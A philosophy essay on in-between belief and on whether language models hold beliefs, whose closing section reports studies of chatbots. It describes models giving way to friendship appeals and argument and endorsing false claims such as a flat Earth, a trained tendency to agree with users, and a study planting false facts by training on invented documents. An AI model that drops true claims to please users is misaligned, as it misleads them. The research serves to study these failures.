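In a note to his 2010 paper, Schwitzgebel suggests that sincerity may require a judgment, meaning what the person consciously takes to be true at that moment, or a smaller cluster of dispositions than belief requires. He has to reject the view, held by some philosophers, that a person can sincerely assert only what she believes. If we apply the idea about judgment to lying, a liar asserts what she judges to be false as she speaks. Geraldine judges at lunch that Adam doesn't smoke marijuana, so she isn't lying.

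This gives the right answer, but it denies belief a role that most of us thought it had. It also works only when the speaker makes a definite judgment. Suppose a caller asks Leah for her old number, and she says "I don't remember" while half suspecting that she could recall it with a minute's thought. It still seems unclear whether she is lying, though the case would be puzzling on any view of belief.

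### Tumulty's forgetful friend

In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty (2014) regards the lack of a yes-or-no answer as an advantage. She agrees that many belief ascriptions are simply true, such as the claim that Michelle Obama believes her husband was born in Hawaii. But she thinks others are neither true nor false, and that we misdescribe people if we insist on a yes-or-no answer.

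In her main example, Frances has a close friend, Harry, who cares a great deal about his birthday. All winter, Frances would have told anyone who asked that it was on 13 April. Then work overwhelms her, and she doesn't call or send a card on the day. Does she believe that Harry's birthday is on 13 April?

Suppose we say no. If we mean that she believes it is on some other date, we confuse forgetting with making a mistake. If we mean that she has no belief about it, we treat her like Harry's new colleague, who has never thought about his birthday. One could reply that Frances, unlike the colleague, is disposed to form the belief as soon as the question comes up. Tumulty answers that the colleague would need evidence, such as Harry's word or his personnel file, whereas Frances would need only to see a bakery window full of birthday cakes, which looks like remembering rather than forming a new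 belief.

Now suppose we say yes. Tumulty thinks we must then explain why Frances did nothing by crediting her with some further state of mind. That state might amount to "it isn't Harry's birthday today", which would make her mistaken again, or to "Harry isn't important", which would give her a motive for forgetting. But people sometimes just forget. Tumulty compares this to singing "Tea for Two" badly, which doesn't require singing some other song.

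Tumulty's argument against "no" is convincing, but her argument against "yes" is weaker. A defender of "yes" can say that Frances has the belief and that stress kept her from retrieving it. This explains her inaction without attributing another attitude toward Harry to her. Tumulty would object that the explanation must also show why the inaction isn't evidence against the belief, but interference excuses people in other cases. The question is then how good an excuse stress is, and Schwitzgebel counts distraction as a fairly weak one.

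Tumulty also argues from the purpose of ascriptions, which we use to shape people as well as to describe them. We tell a smoker "You really want to quit" partly to help make it true, and someone may say "I don't mind feeding your cat" while still talking herself into it. Tumulty thinks such a remark can be appropriate while it is still neither true nor false. If every ascription had to be true or false, she says, we would constantly tell each other things we could see were false. Perhaps we do, since a nurse who calls a frightened child brave may be saying something false but helpful. Tumulty grants that her opponents could say this, so the argument shows that indeterminate ascriptions would fit our habits, but not that there are any.

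### Whether stored representations would be sharper

A representationalist might try to avoid this vagueness by saying that Leah believes her old number was 555-0142 for as long as she has it stored. If storage is a yes-or-no matter, there is a last day on which she believes it, and a scientist might even find it. But that day would come very late. In the ninth year after she moved out, when she can only pick the number out of a list, she would believe it as fully as on the day she left. If some trace survived that no prompt could reach, she would still believe it, even though she couldn't recognise the number.

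Most representationalists avoid this result by requiring that the representation be available for reasoning and action. But availability declines day by day. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum must allow this, since they say that access comes in degrees. The opponent can then repeat the argument about Leah with "available enough" in place of "believes". So representationalists can avoid putting the boundary in the wrong place only by accepting a vague one.

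The view that beliefs are stored representations also faces a puzzle about boundaries that dispositionalism doesn't. Schwitzgebel believes that there are eight planets, and it seems to him that he also believes there are fewer than 9. He then asks whether he believes there are fewer than 10, 11 or 127. A representationalist may say that he has stored one or two of these and can quickly work out the rest. Schwitzgebel objects that this draws a sharp and "surprisingly occult" line across what seems a smooth gradation. This doesn't refute the view, since a line can exist even if it is hard to find. But it is hard to see why anyone who wanted to know what he believed about the planets would care which side of the line a sentence fell on.

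Frise (2018) goes further in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*. He uses research in cognitive psychology to argue that if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it, then there are no stored beliefs. On that view, Leah did not believe that her number was 555-0142 while she was asleep, even on the night before she moved out.

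## Whether the standard depends on the ascriber's interests

In an example of Schwitzgebel's, a child we can call Polly reads while studying for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and she remembers it. But she doesn't know whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She only partly matches the stereotype for believing that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. She will give the right date if asked, but she won't conclude that Europeans landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and she may picture the event quite wrongly.

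Suppose Polly's father wants to know whether she needs more practice for a quiz on historical dates. He would naturally say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. Her teacher, who wants to know whether she is ready for a class discussion of European settlement, would naturally say that she doesn't believe it, or doesn't really. We can represent this difference with the score M by keeping Polly's dispositions fixed and changing only the weights, which are again illustrative.

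| Disposition | How far Polly has it | Weight for the quiz | Weight for the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1620 when someone asks for the date | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Objects if someone says 1720 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Concludes that Europeans landed there in 1620 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Pictures the landing roughly as it was | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Her score is 8.5 ÷ 10 = 0.85 for the quiz and 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 for the discussion. The cut-off is 0.65 in both cases, so her father is right that she believes it and her teacher is right that she doesn't.

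The ascriber's interests can't change every verdict, because changing the weights doesn't affect the result for someone who has all the dispositions or none of them. Schwitzgebel also holds that an excused deviation, such as Joe's silence at gunpoint, normally doesn't count against a belief, whoever is ascribing it. But the ascriber has a lot of freedom when someone has only some of the dispositions. We might say that Ellen believes all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

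Schwitzgebel finds the same freedom in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that a different chemical, "twater", fills its rivers and taps. Many philosophers say that Wayne, on Earth, and his double Dwayne have different beliefs, because Wayne's are about water and Dwayne's are about twater. But suppose both men are water treatment engineers and a miracle swaps them. Wayne's colleagues needn't worry about the project, because Dwayne's opinions on water treatment are, as we would naturally put it, exactly the same as Wayne's.

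### Whose interests matter

According to contextualism, the truth of "Polly believes it" depends on the context of the person saying it, especially on what that person wants to know, so it can change even if Polly doesn't. Schwitzgebel accepts something like this. He denies that the child's mental state varies with the context, but says that how best to describe it depends on "the practical demands of the moment".

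This seems to commit him to the claim that the truth of a description varies, because his definition makes an appropriate match part of what believing is. Without that definition, it could mean only that some true descriptions are more helpful than others. In a footnote he also accepts that a description of someone might be accurate for one ascriber and inaccurate for another with a different stereotype. He calls this relativism "ontologically superficial" because the person's dispositions are the same for both.

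On a different view, whether someone believes something depends partly on her own interests, regardless of who ascribes the belief. In a standard example, Hannah is driving home on a Friday and plans to deposit her salary on the way, but the queue at the bank is long. Suppose her credence that the bank will be open tomorrow is 0.95, and queueing now would cost her the equivalent of $1 in annoyance. If a closed bank would cost her only $5, her expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × $5 = $0.25, so she drives on, just as she would if she took it for granted that the bank will be open. If a large bill is due and a closed bank would cost her $1,000, her expected loss is $50, and she joins the queue.

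In *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, Weatherson proposed, roughly, that people believe something if they are confident enough of it that taking it for granted would not change any choice they face. On this proposal, when little is at stake Hannah believes the bank will be open, and when a lot is at stake she doesn't, although her credence is the same. Weatherson explains in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* that he meant to "renounce contextualism and all its empty promises", so the interests that matter are Hannah's rather than the speaker's.

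In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) describes believing something as taking it to be settled. He credits Dorit Ganson with the strategy of saying what belief is in normal cases and then making an exception for special ones, such as those with high stakes. He also argues that people lose knowledge because the odds are long, meaning that they risk a lot for a small gain, rather than because the stakes are high. For example, if Hannah could check the bank's opening hours for one cent's worth of effort, they would be worth checking even if a closed bank would cost her only $5. Other philosophers grant that the stakes affect whether it is reasonable for Hannah to believe that the bank will be open, but not whether she believes it.

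On Schwitzgebel's account, Hannah can keep her belief. She is disposed all along to drive on if little is at stake and to queue if a great deal is, and the large bill only determines which disposition she acts on. It also seems more natural to say that she queues because so much depends on the deposit than that she has stopped believing the bank will be open.

### The priest and the deacon

Curry goes further than either of these views, holding that a person believes something only relative to someone's way of interpreting that person. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner who has said at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", and who asks a lot of impertinent questions. But she also attends mass every Sunday, recites the creed and never misses a parish barbecue.

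A deacon and a priest agree about everything a woman does, thinks and feels. The deacon, who expects the faithful to accept Church teaching with docility, says she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest, who thinks the surest sign of belief is thoughtful participation in the life of the Church, says she believes in it. Curry thinks they may both be right. She believes relative to the priest's model of that belief and disbelieves relative to the deacon's, much as a raspberry might be dull red relative to Curry's eyes and bright red relative to a bear's. In a later paper, Curry adds that these are objective facts, each relative to an interpreter.

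On this view, the deacon's description can be true even if it serves his purposes badly. His model might make him worse at counselling her, because he tries to instil a belief when he should be strengthening one she already has. Curry says that the deacon would then have good reason to adopt the priest's model, but that his earlier description would not have been false. A contextualist who thinks the ascriber's purposes set the standard could say that the deacon had been using the wrong standard.

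Earlier interpretivists tried to avoid this much relativity. Davidson thought that what people believe depends on the interpretation that makes them most intelligible, while Dennett thought it depends on the one that best predicts what they do. Bruno Mölder appeals to how ordinary members of the community would interpret someone, and would take the two men's disagreement as a reason for at least one of them to revise his description. Curry replies that such standards tell us which models we ought to use, whereas what someone believes depends on the models people actually use. He cites research suggesting that these models differ between cultures and between groups within a culture. But the research shows only that people interpret each other differently, not that all their interpretations are correct.

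Curry reads Schwitzgebel's "appropriate match" as a match with the stereotype held by whoever ascribes the belief. Schwitzgebel concedes part of this in a footnote, but he treats the dispositions as the fundamental facts.

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, defends a "contextual view" of people whose reactions conflict with what they sincerely say, but by context she means the case itself, not the conversation about it. Two visitors to a glass walkway both judge that it is safe and would bet on it. One hesitates before stepping on, and the other, who has a phobia of heights, refuses to step on. Albahari thinks that the hesitant visitor simply believes it is safe and has an alief that it isn't, while the phobic visitor has contradictory beliefs. She distinguishes beliefs from aliefs by their biological function: beliefs track how things are, whereas aliefs get us ready to react quickly.

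So anyone who asks about the phobic visitor should get the same answer, whatever they want to know and whatever model they use. The visitors' own stakes don't explain the difference either, since both face the same drop. Albahari complains that Schwitzgebel treats all such people as in-between believers. But a dispositionalist can distinguish the two visitors, because refusing to step onto the walkway departs much further from the stereotype than hesitating for a moment does.

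### From "appropriate" to the ascriber

Critics can turn the word "appropriate" in Schwitzgebel's definition into an argument against it:

1. To believe that P is to match the stereotype for believing that P to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.
2. What counts as appropriate depends on the purposes of whoever ascribes the belief.
3. So whether someone believes that P depends on the purposes of whoever ascribes the belief.

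Schwitzgebel accepts something close to both premises, but the conclusion looks absurd. Polly's father could apparently deprive her of a belief by changing the subject while she sleeps upstairs. It is also unclear what she would believe if nobody ever talked about her.

A natural reply is that only the application of the word changes. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, but Pluto itself did not change. Similarly, Polly's father's interest in the quiz settles which respects and what degree of match he is talking about. His claim is then that Polly matches the stereotype in those respects and to that degree, which would be just as true if he had never taken an interest in the quiz.

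We can test the reply by asking the ascriber, while he is still thinking about the quiz, whether Polly would go on believing it if he lost interest. He should say yes, because he is still using the quiz standard when he answers. If he later joined the discussion of settlement and said "Polly believes it" there, the sentence might be false, but this would be a fact about the sentence rather than about Polly. The same reply covers children nobody talks about. They have dispositions, and we supply the standard when we ask what they believe.

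I think this is enough to block the argument, but it has a price.

If the standard varies with the ascriber's interests, so does the condition that counts as believing that the Pilgrims landed in 1620. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he regards talk of belief as a convenient way of grouping dispositions that tend to occur together. It is still a little awkward for a definition meant to explain what believing is.

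Even if the standard depends on the ascriber's judgment, an ascriber can be wrong to think a match is good enough. If the quiz turns out to include a question about who the Pilgrims were, Polly's father has misjudged what his own purpose required, and he should take back what he said.

### Bald actors and enough coffee

*Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) presents a theory of how vague words depend on interests. In one example, a casting agent is looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all, and turns an actor away, telling him he isn't bald. The next day the same man auditions to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair, and the agent tells him that at least he is bald. Both remarks seem true, although his hair is the same and the agent compares him with men in general both times.

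Graff analyses "John is tall" as "John has significantly more height than is typical". Whether a difference is significant depends on our interests as well as its size. But we can't use words however we like. Whatever our interests, a clear afternoon sky has to count as blue, and anyone taller than a tall person has to count as tall.

Graff adds a less obvious restriction. If two things are very similar and we are attending to their similarity, we can't apply a vague word to one and withhold it from the other. Suppose you are describing two men in an airport who are almost the same height. You may be free to call both tall or neither tall, but you can't call only one of them tall. Graff explains this by saying that their heights are the same for present purposes, which means that distinguishing them would take more effort than it was worth. Similarly, when a few grains of coffee fall from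 the scoop, replacing them isn't worth the effort.

This helps explain why the argument about Leah's forgotten phone number is so tempting. When we compare day 1,204 with day 1,205, the two days are the same for our purposes, so she has the belief on both or on neither. The boundary must then lie between another pair of days, but it moves when we compare those. So each step in the argument is true while we are considering it, but the steps are never all true together. Graff thinks there is always a boundary somewhere, but points out that supervaluationists could accept the restriction too. Schwitzgebel could therefore use it without giving up in-between believing.

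Graff develops the theory only for adjectives, which come with a scale such as height or cost, so it has to be adapted for "believes". We could use M as the scale, but interests would then matter twice, in choosing the weights and in deciding which differences are significant. The theory would also require believers to match the stereotype significantly better than is typical. Nearly everyone matches the stereotype for believing that water is wet, so hardly anyone would meet this requirement, even though they all believe it.

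Graff's remarks about "enough" fit belief better. On her account, a number of coffee grains is enough for Smith's purposes if having no more than that would not prevent him from achieving them. We could say Polly matches the stereotype well enough for her father's purposes if he can rely on her in the quiz without a closer match. Her teacher can't rely on her that way, because a child who doesn't know that the Pilgrims came from Europe will get lost in the discussion. The standard then depends on purposes, but ascribers can still be wrong about whether someone meets it.

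The theory also complicates the reply that only the application of the word changes. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, contrasts two views of vague words. On one, a word's content changes from one context to another, while on Graff's view the content stays the same and the truth of the statement changes. On Graff's view, being tall would be rather like being famous, since people can stop being famous without changing themselves. If believing were like this, Polly really could stop believing something because other people had lost interest in a quiz.

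Stanley criticises both approaches, and Raffman (2005) defends contextualism against him in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*. Anyone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that Polly's mental state doesn't vary should probably say that the content of "believes" changes. The alternative is that believing is only partly a matter of her mental state.

### Disagreement, repetition and explanation

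Suppose Polly's father says she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, and her teacher answers, "No, she doesn't. She has no idea who they were." The father and the teacher seem to contradict each other, but if they are using different standards, they conflict no more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not."

Contextualists can reply that people in one conversation normally try to settle on one standard, and that her father and teacher disagree about which to use. This fits MacFarlane's view, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, that vagueness is literally indecision about where to draw lines. Their argument would probably end if the father said, "I only meant that she'll get the date right." The priest and the deacon might still argue after fully describing the parishioner, but mainly about how to counsel her. So the reply works fairly well, but it implies that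 people sometimes talk past each other without noticing.

Belief reports also get repeated to people with different interests. Polly's grandmother might hear the father's remark and repeat it to the teacher, who would apply a different standard to the same words and expect Polly to know that Europeans had arrived in 1620. Similarly, a driver may truly say that a hotel is near the station, and a friend who repeats this to someone on crutches will mislead her. We deal with the problem by adding detail. It doesn't arise for most beliefs, because most people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype have nearly all of them, so anyone can safely repeat, for example, that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge.

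Curry has more trouble when one person's ascription changes over time. If the deacon adopts the priest's model, he will now say that the parishioner believes in the resurrection, although she hasn't changed. Most people in his position would add that they had been wrong about her. Curry has to say that the deacon was right both times and has only switched models.

Explanations of action raise a harder problem. Polly writes "1620" in the quiz, and her father says she did so because she believes the Pilgrims landed that year. Whether this explanation is correct surely shouldn't depend on who is asking. Schwitzgebel discusses a related worry, that dispositions can't cause behaviour. He allows that an underlying state of the person may cause it, and that we may even identify this state with the belief, provided the state and the dispositions always go together. Whatever made Polly write "1620"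 did so regardless of what anyone wanted to know about her. Her teacher, who denies that she has the belief, can still say she wrote it because she had memorised the sentence.

But if the standard varies, a state that always accompanies a good enough match for the quiz may not always accompany one for the discussion. "Polly's belief" would then have to name different states in different conversations. A representationalist can say more simply that a stored sentence caused her answer, whoever is asking. But Polly stored "The Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620" without knowing who the Pilgrims were, and the representationalist still has to say whether she believes it.

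## How closely language models match

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

A chatbot may be in a similar position to Polly. It will give 1620 as the year the Pilgrims landed, but we have to ask more questions to find out whether it will also conclude that Europeans landed there. Its answers can show whether it has belief*, a state with the behavioural and cognitive pattern of belief and no commitment to conscious experience, though they can't settle whether it believes anything in Schwitzgebel's full sense, which includes that experience. Some researchers look for beliefs inside the network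 instead. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these methods are too fragile by themselves and that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel proposes that a language model believes* a proposition P if it meets five conditions:

1. **Consistent answers.** When someone asks directly about P, the model consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
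2. **Use where relevant.** It frequently outputs P when P matters to something else it is writing.
3. **Few denials.** It rarely outputs the negation of P, or text that we would read as a claim of ignorance if a person had written it. The same goes for things that obviously follow from P.
4. **Inference.** When P and its other beliefs* together plainly imply some further proposition Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
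5. **Stability.** These dispositions last, unless the model receives new evidence against P.

To match the stereotype for believing that Paris is the capital of France, a model should name Paris when asked for the capital and include it when listing the capitals of Europe. It should not claim that France has no capital. If someone asks where to find the French foreign ministry, it should infer that the ministry is probably in Paris. It should also keep responding in these ways over time.

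Words like "consistently", "rarely" and "commonly" leave the standard as vague for models as it is for people. Schwitzgebel points out that human believers are far from consistent, so the standard shouldn't be too strict. None of the conditions requires P to be true, so a model can believe* something false.

The inference condition involves the model's other beliefs*, so we can't test it for one proposition in isolation. A model that fails to place the ministry in Paris may lack the belief* that Paris is the capital or the belief* that ministries are usually in capitals. Chisholm raised the same difficulty about umbrellas, and we handle it the same way, by taking some of the other beliefs* for granted while we test this one.

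Models can also meet part of the third condition too easily. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't have the answer will never claim ignorance. But its guesses will probably vary from one attempt to the next, in which case it will fail the first condition.

### Whose dispositions count

Before we can test a model, we have to decide what we are testing. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, lists several candidates: the network after its first stage of training, the network plus the standing instructions a company gives it, and the network plus everything in one conversation. Some networks can also take on characters that answer the same question differently. Wilder asks whether we should regard such a network as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent with its own beliefs beneath the characters.

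The bare network is a poor candidate for belief on Schwitzgebel's account. It will tend to continue whatever opening it is given, whether from a pamphlet arguing that the Earth is flat or from an astronomy textbook, so the right opening can get it to produce almost anything. Curry asked whether a person's response would be in character, but a network that continues any text equally well has hardly any character to judge a response against.

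Developers train a chatbot to respond as a helpful assistant with a fairly steady manner. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein refer sometimes to the network and sometimes to the chatbot, but they suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the network and questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot. The chatbot is therefore the natural thing to test on a dispositional account.

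A single conversation can still make a large difference. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason five separate times about a case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. On average, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage came before the question.

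If the probabilities for one player range from 0.2 to 0.7, much of that spread may exist because the model happened to focus on her suspicious vote in one passage of reasoning and on her good excuse in another. But answers from one conversation usually helped predict answers in another, so the conversations had a good deal in common.

The best choice probably depends on the belief. To find out whether a chatbot believes* that Paris is the capital of France, we should look at the assistant across many conversations, since the fact was in its training data. If a user has just told the chatbot that her cat is called Biscuit, only that conversation is likely to contain the information. The conversation is also the better choice for the suspected werewolf, since the model reached its view only by reasoning there. People also reach different verdicts on different days, but they can usually remember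 yesterday's verdict and compare it with today's.

### Which prompts, and how many

We have a rough idea of which conditions are normal for questioning people. For example, they are usually awake and not under threat. There is no such tradition for chatbots, so whoever designs a test has to choose the prompts, the text given to the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model names Paris in 98 per cent of ordinary conversations and in 40 per cent of conversations in which someone is trying hard to make it name another city. If 99 per cent of the conversations we count are ordinary, its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 0.97. If we give the two kinds equal weight, the rate is 0.69. Someone building a travel website would care about the higher figure, while someone worried about propaganda might care more about the lower one, because they are choosing weights for different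 purposes, as Polly's father and teacher did.

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. The same question can therefore get different answers, so "consistently" has to mean "in a high proportion of attempts". Estimating that proportion well takes more than a few attempts. A model that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time still has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of getting five out of five right, if the attempts are independent. Millière and Buckner report a related objection from Keeling and Street, who argue that settings like temperature distort any estimate of a model's confidence that relies on repeated answers.

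### Excuses for a model

A model that writes "The Earth is flat" has an excuse if a user asked it for a story narrated by a member of a flat-Earth society. We can check this excuse as we checked Joe's silence at gunpoint, by seeing what happens when the special circumstance ends. If the user interrupts the story to ask how long a flight from Sydney to Santiago takes, the model should give an answer that fits a round Earth.

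The opposite case is a model that answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" but "Lyon" to "Which city is France's capital?" The change in wording doesn't justify a different answer, so this deviation is unexcused. If it happened often, the model would not believe* that Paris is the capital.

Many failures fall between these. If a company has instructed its chatbot not to discuss medicine, the chatbot's silence about the dose of a drug is excused, as Joe's was. A question with a misleading premise is a weaker excuse, much as distraction is for people. Millière and Buckner make the general point using cognitive science's distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, its underlying ability. Failures don't always show a lack of competence, because something unrelated may have interfered, and success doesn't prove competence either. For example, some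 models that could solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A right answer to the standard riddle may therefore show only that the riddle is familiar.

A model's general tendency to agree with users is harder to classify. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites evidence that training produces this tendency, probably because human raters preferred agreeable answers. Politeness might excuse a false answer given to an insistent user, but only if the model's other dispositions still fit the belief, because agreeableness is a lasting feature of the model, like a foul mood that goes on for years.

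### Paris, manganese and waffles

In 2023 Schwitzgebel informally tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When he suggested that the capital of France was Nice, GPT-4 contradicted him and maintained that it was Paris. When he said he wanted to avoid the capital, it recommended places to visit elsewhere. But it gave inconsistent answers when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table (cobalt). Schwitzgebel concluded that GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France but did not believe* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese.

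On 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the manganese question. It first answered iron. It then correctly worked out that the element two places after manganese, which is number 25, must be number 27, but said that number 27 was iron. Finally, it listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

When he asked again, Claude's answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it could not reliably remember the answer or work it out. It resembled Leah halfway through forgetting her phone number, when whether she can recall it depends on the day and the hint. If Claude had made the mistake and corrected it only once, we could treat the mistake as a slip. A pupil who blurts out "iron" and then counts along the row to cobalt has found the answer, and for a dispositionalist it doesn't matter whether she remembered it or worked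 it out.

Schwitzgebel also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes answered waffles and sometimes eggs, sometimes stated a preference only when pressed, and also reversed its answers. It therefore had no belief* that waffles are better, or that eggs are. A model that always replied that the answer depends on taste, however, could meet the conditions for believing* that neither is better for everyone.

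In the paper that describes these trials, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet his five conditions, though he thought they did very well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His examples are out of date because developers have since released several generations of much more capable models. More systematic tests from 2025 and 2026 better show which conditions models meet, although newer models have also surpassed many of those tested.

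### Asking the same thing in different ways

Sokol and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a team led by Moore (not Botterill's co-author of the same name) reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. Models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. Schwitzgebel's trials with Paris and waffles suggested the same thing.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that a patient had a certain condition. They also asked the question with a statement that the answer would be scored by a formula that rewards honest probabilities, which shouldn't change the probability. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. The added statement made a considerably larger difference for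 Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta.

Smolin and Wilder used a more demanding kind of rewording, where the model has to do some arithmetic to see that the versions are equivalent. Suppose the question is whether to test a patient for kidney disease. One prompt instructs the model to order the test if the probability of disease is above one third. Another offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. If the probability is *p*, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above one third. In the third, a missed case counts as twice as bad as a needless test, which gives the same threshold. A model that puts the probability at 0.4 should therefore say yes to all three.

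Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, and calculated the probability of disease at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no. Weaker models often departed from the instructions and treated the versions differently. In particular, many needed a higher probability before they would take a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they plotted these results, followed the instructions most closely and treated the versions almost identically.

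Smolin and Wilder don't assume that reluctance to bet is irrational, since a cautious person might want better odds before risking anything. On Schwitzgebel's account, such caution would excuse the reluctance, because it comes from an attitude to risk and not from a different opinion about the patient's kidneys. But caution doesn't excuse a model that also treats the other two versions differently.

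### Holding firm under pressure

A model can answer a question firmly and still give way when challenged. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The difference between the two answers doesn't show until a user mentions Sweden.

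Sokol and colleagues tried to make models abandon five facts that almost everyone accepts: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had five fresh conversations with each model about each fact. The tester appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model had only repeated its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the fact. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

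Every model from October 2025 gave way to appeals to friendship, typically within three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the tester established that friends trust each other. Some newer models rejected these appeals and pointed out their inconsistencies. The tester then argued that a model that can't check its own reasoning has no right to reject any particular claim, and if that failed, criticised how the model was arguing. Every newer model eventually gave way too.

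This is evidence against the stability condition, because the tester gave the models no reason to think that the Earth is flat. But the study shows only that failures occur, not how common they are. It records only whether a model gave way in at least one of five conversations, so a model that gave way once is counted the same as one that gave way every time. It also counts "I can't be sure that the Earth is round" as the same kind of failure as "The Earth is flat", although philosophy students often say something like the former when they first read Descartes and still act as if the Earth is round. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would more often concede the argument but keep the belief, but they did not put people through the same conversations, so we don't know how many would have held out.

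The students keep their belief because their other dispositions persist after the seminar. We would need to know whether the same is true of the models. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described ships receding into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon, and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. This might show that the new claim had affected its answers on related topics, as a change of belief would, or it might equally be storytelling. The testers told the models not to pretend and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might play along without saying so. A question about the flight from Sydney to Santiago would help here too.

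The verdict also depends on whose dispositions count. The model rejected the false claim at the start of each new conversation, even after accepting it in an earlier one. If the believer* is the assistant, it still had a strong tendency to affirm that the Earth is round and departed from it under unusual pressure. If the believer* is the single conversation, it may have stopped believing* that the Earth is round when the model accepted the false claim.

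### Drawing consequences

A model that states a fact may be repeating sentences from its training data, and it is hard to know which of its other answers come from the same source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by giving models false facts and then looking for the consequences. For example, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

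They then asked the model, without mentioning the claim, to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much a bakery should spend on maintaining its equipment. These tasks test use and inference together, since ovens that run hotter presumably wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true temperature or the false one.

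Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two other ways of giving a model 24 false facts. One stated the fact persuasively in the instructions at the start of a conversation, and the other altered the network's stored numbers directly. Direct alteration worked badly, often producing one consequence of a fact without the others, like the quiz contestant who says that Napoleon died on St Helena but thinks St Helena is a street in Paris. The training and the instructions both produced answers that fitted the false fact across the tasks, unless the fact was absurd.

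The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model with instructions often abandoned the claim. The trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Giving another trained model, Qwen3 32B, more time to reason made little difference.

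So a model can meet the conditions about use and inference but not the one about stability. The model given instructions resembles an actor who stays in character until someone asks what he really thinks. The trained model meets all three conditions fairly well for plausible falsehoods, so its answers are hard to dismiss as mere repetition.

Training on implausible facts produced in-between cases like Geraldine's. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

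The scoring method probably misses other cases like this, because the researchers left out any answer that did not clearly fit either the true fact or the false one. Excluding those answers is sensible for comparing ways of planting a fact, but a model that hedged in half its answers and gave the false temperature in the rest would get a perfect score.

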